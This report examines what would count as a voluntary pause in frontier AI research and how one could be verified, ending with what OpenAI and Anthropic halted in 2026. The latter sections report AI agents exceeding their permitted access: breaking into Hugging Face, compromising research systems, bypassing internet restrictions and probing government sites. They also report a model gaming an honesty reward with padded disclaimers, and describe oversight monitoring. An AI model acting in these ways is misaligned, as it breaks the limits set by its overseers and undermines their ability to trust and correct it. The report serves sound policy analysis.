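# Voluntary pauses in frontier AI capabilities research: what would count, and how one would be detected

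## Background: how frontier models are built and where the idea of a pause comes from

A voluntary pause in frontier AI research is a company's own decision to temporarily stop some or all of the work that makes its AI models more capable. The companies are frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known early call for a pause came in March 2023. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their training, and outsiders had few ways to check what had stopped. Judging such a halt requires some knowledge of how a lab makes a model, because a lab can stop one part of the work while continuing the others.

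### How a lab makes a model

Most improvements start with a researcher trying a change, such as a new way of filtering the training data, on a small model. If the change helps, the researcher tries it again at larger scale, aiming to get it into one of the company's main models. Work meant to make models able to do more is called capabilities research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how AI tools have changed work inside the company, breaks this research into steps. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to measure it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A problem at any step can delay the whole process.

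The core run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. This is usually the largest training stage, and it uses a great deal of hardware for months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the final run for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, took between 90 and 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing software, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward.

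Labs test a model for ability and dangerous behaviour both during and after training. They then tend to use their strongest models internally before releasing them to customers, sometimes long after training has ended. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI waited six months between training GPT-4 and making it public. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to what a lab is currently training.

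In practice the training stages overlap. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by researchers at Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks that make up frontier research. It groups them by kind of work: deciding what to pursue, designing, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating. The researchers decided against grouping the tasks by training stage because too many of them, such as writing code for experiments, recur at every stage. A lab that postpones a pretraining run therefore removes one very large job from its computers, but most of the tasks on the list can continue as before.

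Spending follows the same pattern. R&D compute is the computing power that a lab spends on experiments and training rather than on serving customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up only about 10% to 23% of what three companies spent on R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation and models that the companies never released. Staff time is harder to apportion, but OpenAI names writing code and running experiments as two of its researchers' major activities. So pretraining is usually the biggest single job, but most of the computing, and probably most of the labour, goes into the exploration around it.

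AI models now do much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. As of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude also "led" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic uses, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. About 30,000 agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools, were working at Anthropic at any one time.

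At OpenAI, agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in November, compared with 3.1 in mid-August and less than one before June. These ratios measure running time, not results, and people still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. OpenAI found that in the six months before September, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Even so, if a lab sent its researchers home but left its agents running, the agents could now complete some experiments without them.

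### What the word "pause" leaves open

Calls for a pause often leave unclear who should decide on it. A lab can halt its own work, as Anthropic did in November 2026 when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Labs can also agree among themselves, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A government can also order a halt. Amodei wants a law that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

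A voluntary halt can be hard to distinguish from a forced one. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, argued that labs have selfish reasons to slow down, since they face massive liability claims if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. A lab that halted for that reason would be acting voluntarily, because nobody ordered it to stop, but partly out of fear of the courts.

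A pause can be unconditional, where a lab stops regardless of what others do, or conditional, where it stops only while its competitors hold back too. Conditional pauses are much harder to check, because someone has to watch every party to the agreement instead of a single lab, and a lab that resumes because a rival broke the agreement has not broken its word. Amodei's position mixes the two. He committed Anthropic to outside scrutiny without waiting for anyone else, but he also wrote that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China, allows.

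Business Standard, in a guide to the debate of September 2026, listed several things that slowing down could mean, including delaying a large training run, holding back a release, restricting access to dangerous capabilities, and requiring more outside evaluation before development proceeds. These measures differ greatly in effect. For example, a lab that holds back a finished model can keep training its successor at full speed and use the unreleased model to help. When OpenAI stopped RL training on its latest models in July 2026, it said that this "did not halt all research".

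### From the 2023 letter to "pacing"

Scientists in other fields had held back research before AI researchers discussed doing so. A 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, discussed the risks of then-new DNA techniques, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits it with helping to keep research from outpacing the understanding of its dangers. The article adds that the parallel with AI may not hold, because commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals may.

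The idea of a pause reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked all labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Other AI development could continue, with the emphasis on making existing systems safer and more accurate.

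Two gaps in the letter would have made any pause hard to judge. The signatories did not explain how verification would work, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. They also did not give a measure of power, such as an amount of computing, that a lab or an inspector could use to tell when a new system had passed GPT-4.

No lab announced a pause in response to the letter. The nearest thing to one came on 13 April 2023, when someone at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Altman about the letter. He said that an earlier draft had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, and added, "We are not and won't for some time." An inspector who checked only whether a GPT-5 run was under way would have concluded that OpenAI was complying. But Altman was describing the company's schedule. He did not present it as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail about where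 a pause was needed. He also said that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4", and SiliconANGLE noted that he gave no sign of pausing work on other models. To call something a pause, one needs a baseline, meaning what the lab would have done, and when, had it not paused. On Altman's account, the baseline for that spring included no GPT-5 run, so the absence of one was not a pause.

Six months after the letter, its organiser, the physicist Max Tegmark, said intense competition had prevented a pause, The Decoder reported. He still thought the letter a success because it had made worry about AI respectable. Amodei later wrote that the letter hadn't persuaded him because models in 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people very effectively, so labs would have had little to study during a pause.

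By 2026 he had changed his mind, and so had many people in the industry. On 28 July employees of several frontier labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

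The signatories asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, not for a pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought so many people were able to sign because the statement used the word "pacing" rather than "pause" or "shutdown". The signatories agreed on little else. *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, reports that Danny Sawyer, a signatory from Google, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the labs would start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

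The signatories' central claim was that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. That pressure is surely real, but a lab could still slow down despite it. Eight days before the statement appeared, OpenAI shut down the service its RL training ran on, after finding that its own agents had compromised its research systems.

Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons to slow the growth of capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if labs spent it on alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend.

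Amodei's plan had three steps: placing independent evaluators inside each lab, with access close to an employee's; setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries; and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators but did not commit to stopping anything. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

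The heads of rival labs backed him within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns the lab SpaceXAI, replied after about an hour, Altman at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at seven in the evening (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Hassabis endorsed the direction and said the details needed work. None of these statements committed a lab to stopping specific work by a specific date.

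President Trump rejected the idea the next day. Speaking in Ireland, he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He conceded that some guardrails were possible but said the United States had to keep its lead over China, and on 14 September he called the warnings a hoax (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Some members of Congress wanted much more than Amodei did. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing for a mandatory pause, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*).

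In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he also announced that Anthropic was postponing its next pretraining run. Whether a chief executive uses the word "pause" is therefore little help in deciding whether a lab has paused.

### Why anyone needs to check

Sacks had responded to the September essay by daring the labs to slow down. He wrote that they needed nobody's permission, and that if they failed to do it voluntarily, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written that would shut out newer competitors. But labs train their models on private computers, which makes a pause hard to verify. If a company had quietly stopped its most important training run that week, Sacks would have had no obvious way to find out. A company that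 announced a halt and kept training would have been nearly as hard to catch.

Rival labs have to judge whether an announced pause is real. A lab that holds back because it believes a false announcement loses ground to a competitor that never paused. If it doubts a true announcement, it keeps racing, and the lab that paused falls behind without getting the restraint it hoped for. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and if rivals' behaviour is what keeps labs from slowing down, much of his plan depends on that step.

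Legislators choosing between voluntary commitments and a legal limit also need to know whether voluntary commitments change what labs do. The public, including investors, relies mostly on announcements. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its six-week delay. The rise cannot have been a response to evidence that the company had kept to the delay, which still had weeks to run.

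## Deciding which work has to stop

Checking whether a lab has paused starts with a list of the work that should have stopped. Without one, the lab and its critics can agree on what the lab did and still disagree about whether it paused.

### Four kinds of halt

A release hold is the narrowest kind of pause. The lab withholds a trained model from customers but continues all other work, including work that uses the model. It gives up revenue and some of its commercial lead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei has said that the company probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. But the lab's research need not suffer, and it may even speed up, because chips that would have served the new model to customers are free for experiments.

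In a run delay, the lab postpones one planned training run, as Anthropic did in November. Researchers keep testing ideas at small scale, RL continues on existing models, and engineers keep preparing the postponed run. The run then includes whatever they learned during the delay, so the lab recovers part of the lost time. If the run would not have been ready on the original date anyway, the lab loses no time.

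A training pause covers all training of the lab's most capable models, including pretraining and RL. The lab may still train small models, prepare data, make its existing models cheaper to run, and improve its agent software, meaning the tools, instructions and memory that let a model carry out long tasks. Much of this work produces knowledge that the lab can use once training resumes. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that trend continued through a six-month training pause, the lab would afterwards need only about 58% as many operations for the same result. The real saving would probably be smaller, since some ideas can be shown to work only in large runs. The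 lab also has to say which models count as its most capable, or it could keep training one slightly smaller than its best.

A research pause stops all capabilities research, including small experiments and the use of AI models to do that research. The lab may continue to serve its existing models, protect them from theft, test them and study how to make them safer. During the pause, new data centres still open, rivals publish findings and researchers keep having ideas, so a lab that resumes after six months could move faster for a while than it did before the pause.

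A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14-day rule, limits what a lab may do with each new model. A lab could combine this with a release hold, a run delay or a training pause.

### What counts as a pause in capabilities research

There is a reasonable case for calling a partial stop a pause. The signatories of the 2023 letter used the word this way when they called for a "pause" only in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Outsiders also have some chance of noticing that a large training run is missing, while small experiments leave hardly any trace. And if only a complete stop counts, a lab that gives up a major run gets no more credit than one that gives up nothing.

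Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes the stricter view that labs should pause AI research and development itself. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The group's model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay, with research continuing, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly low.

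OpenAI's record supports the stricter view more directly. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored nearly the same on the company's measure of pretraining quality. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining and from models that reason step by step before answering. A change in how the models split up text may distort the comparison somewhat. But if OpenAI had promised not to improve its pretraining during those years, it could still have made most of the same progress.

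The phrase "pause in capabilities research" is better used in its stricter sense, because only a research pause stops the research. A training pause is a serious restraint, and "partial pause" is a fair name for it as long as the pause covers RL. Run delays and release holds can also be worthwhile. For example, holding back a model that is good at cyberattacks keeps it away from criminals. But run delays and release holds don't stop capabilities research, and calling them by their own names still gives a lab credit for what it gave up.

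### Limits on compute

Once a lab has chosen how much work to stop, it needs a rule for deciding which jobs that includes. The simplest rule is a limit on the arithmetic operations used to train a model. These operations can be counted, so the lab can promise not to start any training run above a stated total.

Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty, written for states rather than companies, on such numbers. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. For models that existed before the treaty, it would ban further training of more than 10^23 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen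 H100 chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

The drafters would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit operations because these are fairly easy to define and measure, while nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Lawmakers have also used operations, though with very different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26.

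A fixed limit on operations becomes more permissive as methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, 10^24 operations will achieve in two years what takes 9 × 10^24 today. A single invention can bring much of that gain at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

A limit on single runs also misses improvements that need no training, such as better agent software. A lab could split a large run into several smaller ones, each continuing from the last, unless the rule counts all the training that has gone into a model. Most importantly, any limit high enough to allow ordinary safety research will also allow small capabilities experiments. A per-run limit therefore suits a training pause much better than a research pause. A cap on the lab's total R&D compute would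 at least leave less compute for small experiments.

### Limits on capability

A limit on what models can do would address the danger directly. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on such limits, based partly on a measurement called perplexity.

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score the model, researchers take text that was not in its training data and look up the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. They then average the negative logarithm of p over all N tokens:

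log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | all the tokens before it)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, and lower values are better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, and a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on geometric average. At 0.76, the probability is about 47%.

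Those two values come from Pachocki's post, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). On text drawn from OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI saw "transformative capabilities" emerge in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. He expects further leaps between 0.68 and 0.7. Under his proposal, developers would not pass an agreed limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date.

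Perplexity has an advantage over counting operations because the score improves whether a lab uses more chips or better methods, so a new pretraining method would count towards the limit. That matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. A lab can also measure the loss throughout pretraining and stop at the limit. If it relies on tests of specific skills instead, it may learn too late what it has built, or never test for the skill that matters.

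Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes four weaknesses that Pachocki himself listed. Labs use different test texts and training data, which makes scores hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. The lowest achievable score is unknown, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger increases in ability. The most serious weakness for judging a pause is that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. GPT-5.2 had that advantage over GPT-4, but it made little difference to the score.

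Comparing results between labs is possible but awkward. According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its model MAI-2 Base. That figure is comparable with OpenAI's only because Microsoft had access to OpenAI's test text and splits text into tokens the same way. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring bits per byte of text instead. Labs would then not need to split text into tokens the same way, but they would still need common test data.

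Other capability limits rely on tests for dangerous skills. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model fails such tests stops "certain research and development activities", and other developers stop related work until adequate safety measures are in place. Labs have published thresholds for dangerous skills, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that these differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. One option in *AI Breakout Time*, a proposal for an enforceable pause, is to freeze every company at its current level. The current level is also the natural limit for a single lab's voluntary pause. Another option in the proposal lets laggards catch up with the leader, so most of the industry would not halt at all.

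A capability limit also does not specify which work a lab has to stop. If the agreed limit were 0.70, a lab at 0.76 could work at full speed until it reached 0.70. It could then study methods for going further, as long as it did not train a model that passed the limit. Pachocki's proposal would therefore be more useful for deciding when a pause should begin than for checking whether one is under way.

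### Lists of banned work

The MIRI drafters did not think a limit on training runs would be enough. Models improve through both more computing and better methods, so restricting only the computing would let capabilities grow through the methods. Article VIII of their draft restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification of the treaty. It gives four examples:

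- better training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing needed
- training methods that work across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or that evade the limits on operations
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities. An international body would divide restricted research into prohibited work and work allowed under monitoring, and would update the categories as the field changed.

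A lab planning a research pause could adopt the draft's first item and leave out the provisions on chips. The draft also bars states from funding, hosting or supervising prohibited research elsewhere. This rule is worth copying, because a lab could otherwise pay a contractor to run the experiments it had promised to stop.

A list of activities is easier to check than a statement of intentions, since an inspector can look at what each team is doing. But researchers will find work that nobody thought to list, such as agent software. The drafters' commentary says the ban should cover advances in the algorithms used to run models, yet the list mentions only training methods. To apply words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", someone also has to predict how an experiment will turn out. Under the treaty, an outside body would settle such questions, but a lab pausing voluntarily would settle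 them itself.

Scher and colleagues use the opposite kind of list for medium-sized training runs. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list, so new methods would be off limits until approved. This would suit a research pause well. The lab would publish a list of projects that may continue and stop all others. It would then be much harder to keep a project going by renaming it.

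### Capabilities against safety

The lab still has to decide which projects go on the approved list. The obvious candidates are those meant to improve safety, and Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that this exemption depends on the line between capabilities work and safety work, "which the company draws for itself".

Much safety work is dual-use, meaning it makes models both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do harm, and it also makes a better product. If researchers find out how to stop a model cheating on programming tests, later reinforcement learning will reward real success, and the model will become a better programmer. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal why a training method works and how to improve it. Even researchers at an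 honest company can truthfully give safety as the reason for any of this work, so an inspector who asks only about reasons will learn little.

Banning all work that might benefit capabilities would be worse. Most people who want a pause want it so that safety research can catch up, and that research often needs powerful models. The labs would learn very little during a pause that stopped this research.

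### The bird-flu pause of 2012

Influenza researchers faced a similar problem in 2012 and drew their line without reference to purpose. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. The results alarmed biosecurity experts, and on 20 January, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. They took the idea partly from the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA research, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

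In their statement, quoted in Vice's *Much Ado About Bird Flu*, the signatories said they would stop any research on highly pathogenic H5N1 that led to viruses more transmissible in mammals. They would also do no experiments with live viruses already shown to spread between ferrets. They would keep assessing the H5N1 viruses that emerged in nature. If they had exempted work with a protective purpose, nothing would have stopped, because they regarded the transmission studies as essential preparation for a pandemic.

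It was less clear when the pause should end. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization recommended continuing the pause until the relevant authorities had clarified the safety conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. In October three of them argued in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended* that the work should resume and that it would be unreasonable to wait for a final decision from every country.

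The whole group, with one additional signatory, declared the pause over on 23 January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) said that the pause's aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They asked scientists not to restart where the authorities had not yet decided on conditions, which at the time included the United States and US-funded projects abroad. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and longer in some places. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* puts the pause at more than eight months, which fits the call to resume in October better than the declared end.

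A lab could copy the statement's plain description of what would stop and what would continue. But the researchers first set an end date, then replaced it with a condition, and then decided for themselves that the condition had been met well enough. A lab should instead say at the start whether a date or a condition will end its pause, and who decides when the condition has been met.

The US government's later pause used a vaguer label. In October 2014 it stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that biologists use that term for any change that gives an organism new or enhanced properties, and that most such changes have nothing to do with pandemics. He thinks the ambiguity complicated policy and public debate for the next decade. The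 term "capabilities research" could easily cause the same problem.

The rule was more precise than its label. It applied to projects that researchers could "reasonably" expect to make the viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agency heads could grant exceptions for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

Deciding which work had to stop was easier for virologists in one respect, because a ferret experiment is a distinct event in a specialised laboratory. An AI researcher, by contrast, can test a new training method by changing a few lines of code.

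### Rulings on borderline work

The same test can be adapted for AI. A research pause covers any work that a competent researcher would reasonably expect to make the lab's present or future models more capable, whatever the reason for doing it. Dual-use safety work can continue only if it is listed as an exception. The table applies this test to eight activities that a lab and an outside observer might classify differently.

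| Activity | Release hold | Run delay | Training pause | Research pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on an existing top model | Continues | Continues, unless it is the postponed run | Stops | Stops |
| Making models cheaper to run | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops, apart from repairs |
| Better agent software | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Filtering data for the next model | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops, except to remove dangerous material |
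| Using the newest model to write research code | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops for capabilities work |
| Interpretability | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues if listed in advance |
| Alignment training that also makes a model more useful | Continues | Continues | Stops on top models, except urgent fixes | Urgent fixes and listed small-model projects only |
| Testing a finished model | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues for dangers; stops if done to guide training |

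The columns for a release hold and a run delay show that a lab could announce either one and continue almost all of this work without breaking its word.

RL on an existing model is easy to overlook, because a lab can truthfully say it isn't training a new model. Given how much OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 without better pretraining, a training pause that didn't cover RL would hardly count as a pause.

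Making models cheaper to run looks like ordinary business, and it is fair to let it continue under a training pause. A research pause is different because RL and agent research consist largely of running models many times, so a lab that halves the cost of running them can do twice as many experiments on the same chips once it resumes. Repairs that keep the existing service running are harmless.

The ruling on research code will probably cause the most argument inside a lab. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have for years. At the other, a model builds its own successor without human involvement or understanding. A company trying to prevent only the extreme case has to choose a cutoff on that spectrum. A lab pausing research can avoid that choice by judging code by its purpose and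 barring agents from writing code for any experiment their team may not run.

Alignment training needs the most careful treatment. A lab could allow a dual-use project under three conditions: the lab listed the project before the pause began, the project trains only small models, and the results stay out of the next frontier model until the pause ends. An embedded evaluator could check all three without judging anyone's motives. However, some alignment methods can only be tested properly on the largest models, and those tests would have to wait. A lab that is unwilling to delay them should choose a training pause with a stated exception for alignment, and describe it that way.

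If a lab discovers during a pause that a model already in use is helping people to build weapons or break into computers, it should be free to retrain that model at once, much as US agencies could exempt urgent virus research in 2014. But this exception makes cheating easy, since a lab can present almost any update as an urgent fix. The lab should therefore record the problem and how much compute the fix took, and test the model before and after. If the model also becomes much better at programming, the update did more than fix the problem.

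## What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026, and what they kept running

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paused capabilities research as a whole in 2026. OpenAI came closest in September, when it stopped training its most capable models, and stopped much of its internal use of them, for between six and eleven days. The other halts covered part of RL training or delayed a single run. Both companies also withheld some finished models from customers. News reports sometimes made these measures sound broader than they were, so the companies' own wording is the better guide to what stopped.

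### OpenAI's halt in July

On 20 July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and compromised some of the company's own research systems, OpenAI shut down the service that its RL training ran on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, describes what else it stopped:

- OpenAI immediately paused any use of frontier models in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.
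- It stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment".
- It put its largest planned RL run on hold, and had not started it by 18 August.
- It kept a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next model, on hold until they could move to systems that met a stricter security standard. Safety and alignment jobs were first in line to move.

The statement gives no dates for the two-week halt. Counted from 20 July, it would have ended around 3 August.

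OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be "Critical" in cybersecurity, a danger level defined in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Altman gave a third reason in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath, which Mowshowitz quotes. According to Heath, Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

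The two-week halt was a partial training pause. It covered RL, but the statement does not mention pretraining. It was also limited to models "intended for deployment", so OpenAI could have kept training a research model it did not intend to deploy. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. The hold on the largest RL run was a run delay.

Part of the slowdown continued after the halt ended. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running a trained model) being monitored.

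The public learned of this in stages. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back Astra, and quoted a White House official who said the company had told the administration voluntarily. The full statement came 11 days later, 29 days after the shutdown, when the two-week halt was probably over. Outsiders relying on announcements could not have checked the halt while it lasted.

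It is still unclear whether the largest RL run has started. Heath wrote in August that it was for a future model, not for Astra. OpenAI later announced that it had resumed RL training of its "frontier models" on 1 October, after a separate halt, but that phrase may or may not include the postponed run. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't show that the run has started, since a lab can produce a new version with smaller runs. Until OpenAI or an evaluator with access addresses this run specifically, the safest description is a run delay of unknown length.

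### Anthropic's halt in the summer

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on 31 August, lists what the company stopped in response.

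Anthropic paused cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models by outside groups, and briefly paused its own. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments" on those models for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, the software the model works in, and the rules for scoring its work. Anthropic trains each model on a mix of many environments, so training could have continued in the others.

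Press accounts differed over how much had stopped. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks", which sounds like a broad training pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) was closer to the original post and specified higher-risk environments. The post's statement that "The majority of RL has resumed" could mean either that Anthropic had stopped a great deal of RL or that most of the paused environments were running again. On either reading, some risky environments remained off at the end of August, and the post mentions no halt in pretraining. Anthropic's pause was a partial halt of RL, probably narrower than OpenAI's.

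The halt in evaluations hardly counts towards a pause in capabilities research, because suspending safety tests mainly leaves a lab knowing less about its models' risks. Anthropic had a good reason to suspend these tests, since the incidents had occurred during them.

Anthropic gave no exact dates for the halt in training. The halt was mostly over when Anthropic published its post, 32 days after it disclosed the first incidents. The post also revealed two interruptions from earlier in the year.

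In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and padding its answers with disclaimers to collect a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company went back to a copy saved before the problem began and changed the training environments.

In April it froze all changes to the environments used in its main RL runs for about a month. Staff were producing environments faster than the company could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments and restored those only after fixing them.

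Anthropic describes the April measure as a freeze on changes, not on training, so existing runs could presumably continue. The repairs were meant to stop models learning to cheat, but they may also have improved Anthropic's RL. It would be generous to call this any kind of pause. The public learned of the freeze more than four months after it began.

### OpenAI's halt in September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions meant to keep it off the internet. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

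OpenAI then went much further than it had in July and decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It also abandoned the run in which the incident occurred, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised what the agent did.

The announcement came on Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI attributed the halt to the training run of 20 September, although the headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, suggests a connection to the website incidents.

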